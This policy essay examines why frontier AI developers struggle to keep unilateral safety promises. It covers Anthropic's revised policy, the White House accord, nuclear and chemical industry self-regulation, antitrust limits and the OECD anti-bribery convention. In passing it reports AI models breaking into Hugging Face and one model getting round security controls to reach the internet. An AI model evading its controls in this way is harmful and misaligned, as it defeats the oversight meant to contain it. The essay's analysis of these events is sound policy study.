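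Anthropic (2026) also described problems that have less to do with rivals when it announced the new policy. It often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but these results were not enough to show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive. Anthropic added that some future safeguards might be impossible for any company to build alone, citing the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

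Fear of falling behind explains only part of the change, because a developer with no competitors would still have ambiguous tests and be unable to keep out the best state hackers. But an enforceable regime might help with security, since the security level Anthropic recommends depends on the strongest likely attackers outside a credible regime. Developers inside it would not have to treat one another as potential thieves, so bringing in more rivals could make the precautions cheaper as well as fairer.

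Williams and Freund at first disliked the new policy but came to support it, with reservations. They think Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise, pause when necessary and fall behind. It could keep the promise but use the exception, which would tempt it to understate the extra risk from its models. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which they think was the best option. They also value the new Risk Reports, in which Anthropic must assess the overall danger from its models every three to six months. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by the risks that other developers create anyway, it must describe what it knows about those developers' models and safeguards, and its board and an oversight trust must approve the report.

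They still think that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible warning because it is costly, and it might have pushed governments to act. A report in which Anthropic admits to high risk but defends the release won't have the same effect. They also note that Anthropic could have made more commitments that did not depend on rivals, such as minimum spending on its safety goals. They argue that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic ought to campaign harder for regulation.

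### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did, and to help that project instead. That commitment depended on a rival's conduct.

OpenAI's later policy, the Preparedness Framework, has a clause that works in the other direction. Under the April 2025 version, which OpenAI replaced in November 2026, it could reduce its safeguards if another developer released a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. OpenAI had to confirm beforehand that this had happened, so it could not use the clause without information about its rivals. It also had to judge beforehand that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and remain more protective than the other developer. The clause resembles Anthropic's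 2024 exception but has more conditions.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is closer to Anthropic's current approach. Google DeepMind treated some safeguards as recommendations to the whole industry, because they would do society little good unless every relevant developer adopted them. It also said that its own adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others did the same. This reservation is broader than Anthropic's, and vaguer, because Google DeepMind did not specify what evidence about its rivals would commit it to act.

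### Amodei's plan to slow the frontier

In September 2026 Amodei began the sort of campaign that Williams and Freund had asked for. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second is that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July, which he thought every developer should treat as if it had happened to them.

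He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- Each company gives embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access, the means to check its safety practices. Anthropic committed to this alone and asked governments to require it of others.
- Companies in democratic countries agree common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
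- Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic has promised unconditionally to let others monitor it, but it leaves any serious slowdown to agreements. This order makes sense in game theory, because monitoring does Anthropic relatively little harm and gives its rivals better information about it, whereas a long slowdown could make it lose the race.

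On 30 November, Amodei (2026) turned to legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing a federal law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Constantin reports that companies would assess risks whenever they started training a new frontier model or using one internally. Amodei adds that a White House accord had meanwhile recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry.

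Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that a federal AI law should mostly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with the law. He argues that the United States has enough of an advantage over China to take reasonable precautions, and has other means of holding China back. He wants the United States to hold safety talks with China and keep controlling exports to it.

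He rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he writes that if Anthropic came to believe AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". He does not make that promise conditional on what rivals do, which is hard to reconcile with a policy that assumes the world may be less safe when a careful developer stops alone.

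### What OpenAI asked for

OpenAI's position changed over the same months. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that at a staff meeting in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies. On 11 September, Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026) reported that the company now supported national legislation.

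Ten days later, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* proposed a mechanism to make national and international standards complement each other, along with common measurements and common procedures for reporting incidents. OpenAI wanted the United States to lead the effort and the standards to cover recursive self-improvement, as The News International's *OpenAI calls for US to take lead in global efforts* (2026) noted. Altman argued for global standards at the UN Security Council on 23 September. He told the council that no level of catastrophic risk from AI was acceptable, according to Stanciuc's *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (2026).

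Shared measurements would help a developer in A's position even without penalties. Anthropic's appendix requires the company to compare its safeguards with its competitors', which is hard to do if every company tests and reports in its own way.

OpenAI published two further principles on 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's essay. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how far superintelligence (AI much more capable than people) may exceed human abilities. The limits could rise as safety methods and human capabilities improve. Developers would also have to show that their safeguards work before each step up in capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

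The two men wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their next sentence: "This is a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make." Taken literally, OpenAI's refusal does not depend on other labs making the same commitment, but the limits are a proposal for the industry to agree on.

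### How much can a company do alone?

Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, mocks the head of a leading AI company for worrying about a pace he helps to set. The criticism is fair, and both companies slowed some of their work in 2026 without waiting for a law.

Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the models' alignment and protection against theft. It will wait longer if it is not satisfied by then. It also held back the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and began moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety work, Constantin reports. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" given how close the leading US companies are to one another. The day before his essay, Google DeepMind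 had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models, so at least one competitor was continuing to advance.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. Amodei himself recommends 60 to 90 days. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) points out this gap and attributes it to competition and pressure from investors. If that explanation is right, the difference of 46 to 76 days roughly indicates how much longer Anthropic would wait if its rivals had to wait too. This estimate is very rough because Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment and may extend them.

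OpenAI had acted earlier, and from a weaker commercial position. Its second-quarter revenue was $6.7 billion, against more than $11.5 billion at Anthropic, and some of its investors were already disappointed. In August it suspended one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes both decisions to the Hugging Face break-in and early signs that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. New monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covered, according to Yicai's *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026). *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after one of them got round security controls and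 reached the internet.

These decisions count against the simplest version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which no company ever slows down alone. They also suggest that such restraint is limited. The delays with fixed lengths lasted weeks, and OpenAI had just suffered serious security failures, which gave it selfish reasons to fix its systems. No leading developer is yet known to have given up a year, or its competitive position, for safety.

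Outsiders also have trouble telling why a developer has paused. Liu reports that some online commentators suspected marketing, and others wondered whether "paused for safety" might become a standard excuse for a disappointing training run. If a rival can't tell whether the pause is real, the pause gives it little reason to be careful in return.

### Race to the top, or a leader protecting its lead?

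Anthropic has long argued that it can improve its rivals' behaviour by competing with them. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", in which one company shows that a precaution is practical and others copy it to attract staff and customers. In his November essay, he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over. He claims that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice afterwards.

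There is some evidence that AI developers follow one another's safety measures. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first, and some companies added similar filters against biological weapons. But companies can just as easily follow a rival that weakens its commitments. Williams and Freund worry that others will cite version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding anything like its Risk Reports.

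Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's "top" is still far too low, and that the company encourages everyone else to race to superintelligence by racing there itself. Amodei acknowledges that a leading company speeds up the whole field as well as having more influence over the others, but he maintains that Anthropic's record justifies its strategy overall.

Others see a broken promise. Williams and Freund report that many people had understood the commitment to pause as binding, and that Anthropic let them think so despite the exception in a footnote. Anthropic replies that it preferred to admit the difficulty openly and early rather than define the future safeguards so weakly that it could easily comply. That is a reasonable defence of the new policy, but it doesn't excuse letting people believe the old commitment was binding. The episode gives other developers a reason to discount any promise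 that Anthropic can rewrite by itself.

The regulatory-capture objection is that AI companies want rules that serve them, for instance by imposing costs that only large firms can afford. Amodei mentions the accusation in his September essay and says Anthropic has supported regulation despite it. His proposals fit the charge only in part. A company seeking protection would normally want federal law to override stricter state laws and compliance to shield it from lawsuits, and he opposes both. Anthropic's policy also recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens. But Anthropic already does some of what the law would require, so complying would cost it less than a rival starting from nothing. A conscientious developer that had acted first would have the same advantage, so the advantage does not establish Anthropic's motives.

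Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed slowing the race. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He may have meant that no developer would lose by being careful, which is the purpose of assurance, but the phrase could also mean that the leading developer would keep its lead.

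Whether a speed limit keeps companies in their current order depends on how lawmakers write it. If every company must wait 60 days after every model, they all slow down together and the leader keeps its lead. If only models that advance the frontier trigger the wait, as in Anthropic's voluntary version, the leader waits while those behind it catch up. Altman and Elon Musk, who both run competing companies, responded favourably to the September proposal, according to Karpf. They may have shared Amodei's fears or liked the idea of a slower Anthropic, but they evidently didn't expect the plan to shut them out.

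Karpf's larger complaint is that, even if Amodei's concern is genuine, the public should not entrust so much power to the head of one company or let the industry regulate itself. Amodei's stated position is largely the same, since he asks for legislation and outside evaluators. But until a legislature acts, Anthropic sets the length of its own waiting period and can change it at any time.

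## Can developers police one another without governments?

Anthropic can rewrite its own promises, so its rivals have reason to discount them. A joint promise by several companies could give more assurance if each could check whether the others were keeping it and penalize those that broke it. The US nuclear and chemical industries both tried similar arrangements after serious accidents, with very different results. AI developers took a smaller step in this direction in September 2026.

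### The White House accord

On 29 September, Donald Trump and the heads of six companies signed a short document titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Press reports also call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after the president's new name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI (now part of SpaceX) and the chipmaker Nvidia. Five of them sent their chief executives, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for his company. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of the text, which commits each company to four layers of controls and auditing:

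- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and stop models from hacking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and gets problems fixed
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who also assesses whether they work
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the teams and auditors, and makes sure the company fixes what they find

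The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They committed to the measures even though they accepted that legislators might one day make them law (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, points out that leading developers already had internal controls. OpenAI's controls had failed to keep the model behind the Hugging Face break-in off the internet. The accord probably adds most by having someone outside the company check such controls.

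The safety commitments that major AI developers reached with the White House set no deadlines or penalties. Trump called them "morally binding". He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with wrongdoers but, as Duball observes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, left out the Federal Trade Commission. The commission can sue companies that deceive the public, so it is an obvious agency to act on a broken safety promise. No foreign developer signed, and neither did Microsoft or Amazon. The auditor's findings go to the audited company's own board, so a rival may learn nothing from them.

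Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the job as done. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed it as a path towards self-regulation, with questions still open. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that such promises need to be backed by binding enforcement or federal oversight.

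The government has since added some structure. In early October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). On 3 December, its officials met the six companies and agreed dates. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The White House said the companies "will aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the same day (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

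Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish. A company could therefore meet every deadline before anyone had completed an audit. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells AI assessments, so she has a commercial interest in the answer, but the question is a good one because an auditor hired by a developer may also want the next contract.

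### How nuclear operators watched one another

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year. Political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of it *Hostages of Each Other*, because an accident at any plant could turn the public against every utility, even those that ran their own reactors well.

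The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends a team to each plant roughly every two years. The team includes experienced staff from other utilities, who watch the operators at work. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It doesn't publish the grades, but shows each plant's grade to the industry's chief executives at a private annual meeting. An executive whose plant gets a bad grade has to face colleagues whose own businesses the plant is putting at risk. The grades also affect the premiums a utility pays to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer the utilities own together.

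Peer pressure did not always work. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO's president then sent the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, a scathing letter about its management, and the company's chairman and president both left in 1988. Rees concludes that INPO's authority rests partly on the NRC. A utility that ignores private criticism from its peers risks a public and far more expensive order from the regulator.

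Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two a year in the early 1990s. INPO doesn't deserve all the credit, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. Both bodies could also miss serious problems. They had been inspecting the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio for years when workers found, in 2002, that acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining.

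In 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster, operators extended the idea across borders by founding the World Association of Nuclear Operators, with members on both sides of the Cold War. So companies from hostile states can agree to inspect one another, at least when an accident anywhere would hurt them all. But no international equivalent of the NRC backs the association, and where the national regulator is weak, it can do little more than persuade. The owner of the Fukushima Daiichi plant was a member when three of its reactors melted down in 2011.

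### How the chemical industry did without sanctions

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Canadian chemical companies started the Responsible Care programme the next year, and the main American trade association adopted it in 1988. Members had to accept principles and six codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution and running processes safely. Each member reported on its own progress. In its first decade the programme had no compulsory outside inspections, and the association did not expel members for falling short.

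Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used a federal inventory in which factories report their toxic emissions, covering more than 3,000 chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each emission by its toxicity, then compared each facility with what they would expect from one of its size and line of business, since a large pesticide maker will always emit more than a small soap factory. They combined the facilities' results into a score for each company and compared how quickly members and non-members improved.

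Members polluted more than comparable non-members to begin with. King and Lenox found no evidence that the programme made them improve faster, and some evidence that they improved more slowly. They attribute this to opportunism. A company could join and benefit from the programme's reputation while changing little, because outsiders couldn't tell which members were following the codes. In Askell and colleagues' inequality, such a scheme can raise c, the payoff from being the only careless company, because that company shares the reputation that careful members earn.

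The factories in the study estimated their own emissions, and non-members may have copied good practices from members, which would hide some of the programme's benefit. The results for accidents were also different from those for pollution. In two 2013 studies covering 1988 to 2001, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found in one that members' plants emitted about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants, and in the other that membership reduced the likelihood of accidents by about 70%. This may be because an explosion destroys the owner's equipment and kills its staff, while the neighbours suffer most of the harm from routine pollution. If so, self-regulation helped most where companies already had selfish reasons to be careful.

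In 2005 the American association began requiring certification by outside auditors. All three studies stop short of that date, so they can't show whether certification repaired the programme. The auditors certify that a company has a working management system, and a company could presumably pass without polluting less. The AI accord has a similar weakness, because its auditors assess whether a company's controls operate as the company intended.

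### When cooperation looks like a cartel

Sam Altman's idea of a coordinated pause and Amodei's common limits on pace would both go beyond shared inspections, because rivals would be agreeing on how much to produce, or when. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company that breaks it can be criminally fined $100 million or more, its executives can go to prison for up to ten years, and private plaintiffs can sue for three times their losses.

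Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the US Supreme Court considered a professional body's ban on competitive bidding. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures. The court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and an industry could not exempt itself by calling competition unsafe. A conscientious AI developer would want to make almost the same argument as the engineers.

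A common safety standard can become a maximum if companies promise one another not to exceed it. Carmakers have given the authorities reasons to be suspicious of such standards. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American manufacturers, alleging that they had agreed to hold back pollution-control devices, partly by coordinating when to install them. The companies settled without a trial. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required.

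The legal risk depends on what the developers agree:

| Agreement | Competition-law risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on output, training or release dates | High | Customers get less, or get it later, and the leader may keep its lead |
| Common safety standards | Moderate | Acceptable if open to all and treated as a minimum, but members could use them to exclude rivals |
| A shared auditor | Fairly low | The auditor must not pass on prices or launch plans |
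| Warnings about attacks and vulnerabilities | Lowest | Rivals learn about a threat and little about one another's business |

In 2014 the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The same reasoning should apply when one AI developer warns another that a certain trick gets models to explain how to make a nerve agent.

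The accord restricts neither output nor release dates, so it seems fairly safe under antitrust law. The companies' regular meetings are riskier if they discuss launch plans. Trump's signature would not protect them, because the Supreme Court held in *Socony-Vacuum* (1940) that officials' informal approval cannot make an illegal agreement legal. A friendly administration might not sue, but state attorneys general and private plaintiffs still could.

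Congress can make an exception to antitrust law. A July 2026 bill from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, would create one for cooperation on AI safety, but it has not become law, so developers cannot rely on it. Sharing information is already fairly safe legally, so an exemption for it would change little. An exemption for joint pauses would change much more, but leading companies could abuse it more easily. Neither exemption would stop the EU from applying its own competition law. Companies that want a speed limit on AI development can more safely lobby for a law imposing one than agree on it among themselves, because US courts protect joint lobbying even when the result would restrict competition.

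### Which of the nuclear industry's advantages does AI have?

INPO's inspectors came from outside the plant, its grades reached people whose opinion mattered to the chief executive, and a bad grade cost money. Responsible Care in the 1990s lacked all three features. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, an expected penalty of just over 1 point was enough to make a company comply if it was confident its rival would too. Embarrassment and higher insurance premiums could be enough for a utility, but they would have to be far larger to outweigh the billions a frontier developer might gain by releasing first.

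The accord provides for outside auditors but does not yet set common grades or consequences for doing badly. Developers could add both without a new law. They could let one body inspect all of them by the same method and show the results to every signatory's chief executive. Insurers could charge more after a poor result. Deutscher reports that a startup, AIUC, has already published a standard for AI safety audits. However, insurers would find it harder to price a catastrophe that has never happened than a factory fire.

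Nuclear utilities also competed with one another less than AI developers do. In the 1980s, American utilities mostly sold electricity in their own territories at prices that state regulators set, so one utility lost little by showing another how to run a reactor. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a presidential commission recommended an INPO-like body for offshore drilling but recognised that oil companies' competition and secrecy would make it harder to run. AI developers are closer to oil companies in this respect, since they compete for the same customers and guard their methods.

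AI developers also aren't hostages of each other to the same degree. A customer who loses faith in one model can switch to another, so one company's accident may benefit its rivals. Nick Reese, a former Homeland Security official, told Huamani and Chan (*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026) that people don't tolerate airline crashes but do tolerate significant AI failures. A large enough disaster could change that, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power, but the incentives would then improve only after serious harm had been done.

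The biggest gap is that no American agency can order a frontier developer to stop, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) did with the Peach Bottom nuclear plant. California's maximum fine is small compared with a shutdown. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a partial remedy on 14 July, according to Tabassi and Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations. The leading AI companies would fund a US-led standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Fortune (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the White House was considering a similar body, also under the SEC.

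Such a body could have real sanctions. A Cato Institute analysis explains that FINRA can investigate and fine its members, and that expelling a broker may shut it out of the industry. The same analysis warns that the SEC, which at first held its power in reserve, gradually took over more of what had begun as self-regulation. An AI body funded by its largest members would need somebody to stop them from writing the rules against smaller rivals, though opponents of federal control may dislike the government taking that role.

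A proposal in Lawfare would give the supervisor power to approve or send back the body's rules, confirm its board, hear appeals, and punish the body itself. The SEC could fill this role because it knows how to oversee industry bodies, but it lacks the technical staff and security clearances to judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon. A new agency would suit the role better but could take years to create. Another Lawfare article argues that AI rules must work before release, because a court acting afterwards may be too late to undo the harm.

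Even a strong American body would have trouble with a company like B. Expulsion ruins stockbrokers because they need access to the American market, but B could ignore an expulsion notice because it never joined the organisation.

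## What happened when one country bound its own companies first?

A government that can't reach company B can still bind company A, and then try to persuade B's government to bind B. The United States did this with bribery. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) of 1977 made it a crime for American companies to bribe foreign officials to win business. No other country had such a law, and it took twenty years to get the other rich countries to promise one.

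### Twenty years alone

Congress passed the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act after the Watergate investigations uncovered secret corporate funds. More than 400 American companies had admitted to questionable or illegal payments worth over $300 million. The act forbids bribing foreign officials. It also requires companies whose securities trade in the United States to keep accurate books, which makes it illegal to record a bribe as a consulting fee. Prosecutors came to rely on the accounting rules because a false entry is easier to prove than corrupt intent.

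American companies complained that they were losing contracts to rivals who could still bribe. This was plausible, since most rich countries allowed their companies to bribe foreign officials, and Germany let companies deduct the bribes from their taxes. James Hines found in 1995 that American business had suffered in bribe-prone countries after 1977, as Basarikkasap (2024) notes in a literature review. Hines concluded that the law had weakened American companies without doing much to reduce bribery. But an earlier study by John Graham found no loss of market share for American exports to corrupt countries.

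A company bound alone will want the rule repealed or extended to its rivals. In 1988 Congress narrowed the act, for example by no longer holding companies liable for bribes they merely had reason to know about, and told the president to negotiate similar rules with the other members of the OECD. Talks began in 1989, and the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention followed in 1997. By the time it came into force in February 1999, American companies had been bound alone for more than 21 years.

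### How the convention works

Each member must make it a crime to bribe a foreign official, and must prosecute its own companies and citizens for doing so abroad. Article 5 forbids members to let national economic interest influence these investigations. The convention has no court and no power to fine anyone. Instead, members review one another in phases:

- Phase 1 checks whether the country's law meets the convention's standard.
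- Phase 2 checks whether the country is applying that law.
- Phase 3, which began in 2010, concentrates on whether the country actually investigates and punishes bribery.
- Phase 4 follows up on unfinished recommendations and the country's particular weaknesses.

Reviewers visit the country and hear from companies, academics and campaigners as well as officials. According to the OECD's *Working Group on Bribery* page, the members then adopt a report by "consensus minus one", so the country under review can't veto it. The OECD publishes the report. If a country still does too little, the other members can issue a press release or send a high-level mission.

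The reports can be harsh. The Phase 3 report on Australia criticized the country because 28 referrals to the police had led to prosecutions in only one case. Britain was criticized too after its government stopped an investigation in 2006 into the arms maker BAE Systems' Saudi contracts, and its commitments under the convention were a strong motive for its Bribery Act of 2010. But a government that doesn't mind the embarrassment can carry on as before. Drago Kos, who then chaired the group, admitted that it could not literally force its members, as sovereign states, to do anything.

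### Reaching Siemens through the stock exchange

Besides relying on other governments, the United States could apply the FCPA directly to foreign companies that list securities on American exchanges. One of these was the German engineering company Siemens, which had joined the New York Stock Exchange in 2001.

German police raided Siemens's offices in November 2006. The SEC eventually counted at least 4,283 bribes, totalling about $1.4 billion, to officials around the world. In December 2008 Siemens agreed to pay $450 million to the US Department of Justice, $350 million to the SEC and €395 million to prosecutors in Munich. The total was about $1.6 billion, including a German fine of €201 million from the year before. Siemens pleaded guilty in the United States to accounting offences, not to bribery.

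For an American competitor, this was much closer to equal enforcement. But American authorities had jurisdiction over Siemens only because it had listed its shares on an American exchange to attract investors, and they could not have raided its Munich offices themselves. A company can also choose not to list there, or can delist, as Siemens did in 2014.

Punishing foreign companies might also shame their governments into action. Sarah Kaczmarek and Abraham Newman reported in 2011 that countries whose companies had faced an American case were about twenty times as likely to start enforcing their own bribery laws. Acorn and Allen re-examined this in *Transnational Legal Spillover* and found that American cases no longer predicted enforcement at home once they accounted for how much each country exported to corrupt places. Countries that did more business in those places had more bribery to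 prosecute.

### Did the bound companies bribe less?

The convention makes this hard to study, because a manager who could go to prison for a bribe is unlikely to admit to one in a survey. Jensen and Malesky (2017), in *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements*, avoided this problem with a list experiment on foreign companies in Vietnam. They gave half the companies a list of three innocent steps for getting a business licence, such as following the procedures on a website, and gave the other half the same list plus a fourth step, paying an informal charge to speed things up. They asked each company how many of the steps it had taken, but not which ones. The companies with the longer list reported 1.882 steps on average and the others 1.629. The difference, 0.253, implies that about 25% had paid a bribe.

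Jensen and Malesky then compared companies that had entered Vietnam before and after Phase 3 began in 2010. The share that bribed fell from 30% to about 22% among companies from member countries, and rose from 21% to nearly 27% among companies from non-members. After adjusting for differences such as industry and company size, they estimated that bribery among members' companies fell by 19.3 percentage points relative to the others. Most of that difference came from non-members' companies, whose bribery rose by 14.4 points in the adjusted figures, which leaves a fall of only about five points for members' companies.

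The change in bribery depended heavily on enforcement at home. If a company's home country had investigated or punished any foreign bribery in the previous year, bribery fell by 22.5 points relative to non-members' companies, or about eight points in absolute terms. If the home country had done nothing, bribery stayed about the same. Jensen and Malesky credit the convention with some effect even there, arguing that bribery would otherwise have risen as it did among non-members' companies. They suggest that companies feared for their reputations. But the comparison with non-members' companies overstates the convention's benefit if the convention itself caused their bribery to rise.

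The experiment also could not detect companies that stopped paying bribes themselves and hired somebody else to pay them, because it counted hiring a local law firm or consultant as an innocent step. Jensen and Malesky found no robust fall in kickbacks on government contracts, though few of the companies bid for such contracts and the survey could not date the kickbacks to before 2010.

### Did the bribes move to other companies?

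Jensen and Malesky had not expected bribery to rise among non-members' companies. Chapman, Jensen and colleagues offered an explanation in *"Leakage" in International Regulatory Regimes* (2021). In their model, companies decide whether to enter a foreign market, and each earns less as more of them enter. A company can enter honestly or pay a bribe that guarantees access. A treaty makes bribery more expensive for some companies, so fewer of them enter. That leaves more profit for companies outside the treaty, so a bribe becomes a better investment for them.

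Survey data from Vietnam from 2010 to 2017 fitted the model. After Phase 3 began, countries that enforced the convention accounted for a smaller share of new foreign companies and capital, while non-members and weak enforcers accounted for a larger share. Companies from enforcing countries were also more likely to hide bribes by subcontracting to local businesses. According to *Did the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention Increase Bribery?*, a summary of the research from the Duke Center for International Development, the rise among outsiders offset the fall among members' companies.

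There are other possible explanations. Jensen and Malesky suggested that bribery might have been increasing throughout Vietnam, or that officials were demanding more in bribes from outsiders to replace lost income. Chapman and colleagues had no direct measure of competition, and all their data came from one country.

Crippa, Malesky and Picci (2026) ran the first global test in *Unpacking Compliance and “Leakages” in International Regimes*. They collected 1,445 alleged cases of cross-border bribery from 2000 to 2019, but used only the 658 that first came to light outside the briber's home country, because otherwise the countries that investigated bribery most aggressively would have looked the most corrupt. They then compared countries before and after each entered Phase 3.

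Six years after a member entered Phase 3, its companies were involved in about one fewer bribery case a year, relative to companies from countries not yet in Phase 3. Members had averaged only 0.74 cases a year beforehand, so even a fall to zero could not account for the whole difference. Either bribery would have grown anyway, or companies from the other countries were bribing more.

To separate the two effects, Crippa and colleagues looked at how much members' companies competed with outsiders in each foreign market. Where competition was weak, Phase 3 reduced bribery by 0.0007 cases a year for each pair of countries, and they attributed all of that reduction to compliance. Where competition was strongest, the gap between members and outsiders widened by 0.002 cases. They attributed the extra 0.0013 to outsiders bribing more. If they are right, the convention caused almost twice as much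 bribery as it prevented in those markets.

This calculation assumes that members' companies cut their bribery equally in every market. If they had more bribes to give up where competition was fierce, some of the 0.0013 is really compliance. The study also counts only detected bribery. Still, the leakage in Vietnam now seems less likely to be unique to that country.

Bound companies don't always lose business, either. In a separate study of 3,871 companies, *Do corporate regulations deter or stimulate investment?* (2025), Crippa found that those under the convention were 27% more likely than others to invest in moderately corrupt countries and 52% less likely to invest in extremely corrupt ones. A law against bribery may help a company refuse officials who would do business without a bribe, but it is less useful when officials insist on one.

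### How many members enforce it?

By the end of 2024, members had convicted or otherwise sanctioned at least 752 people and 315 companies for foreign bribery in criminal proceedings, and imposed another 201 civil or administrative sanctions. But 16 of the 46 members had never reported any sanction, according to the OECD's *5 key data insights* (2026). New criminal sanctions against individuals had also fallen, from about 30 a year before 2022 to about 22.

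Transparency International's *Exporting Corruption 2022* (2022) uses a stricter standard, because it judges enforcement against each country's share of world exports. The anti-corruption group rated 47 large exporters, four of them outside the convention. Only the United States and Switzerland, with 11.8% of world exports, were active enforcers. Thirty-eight countries, with 55% of exports, did little or no enforcement. They included China, the largest exporter, which has never joined the convention.

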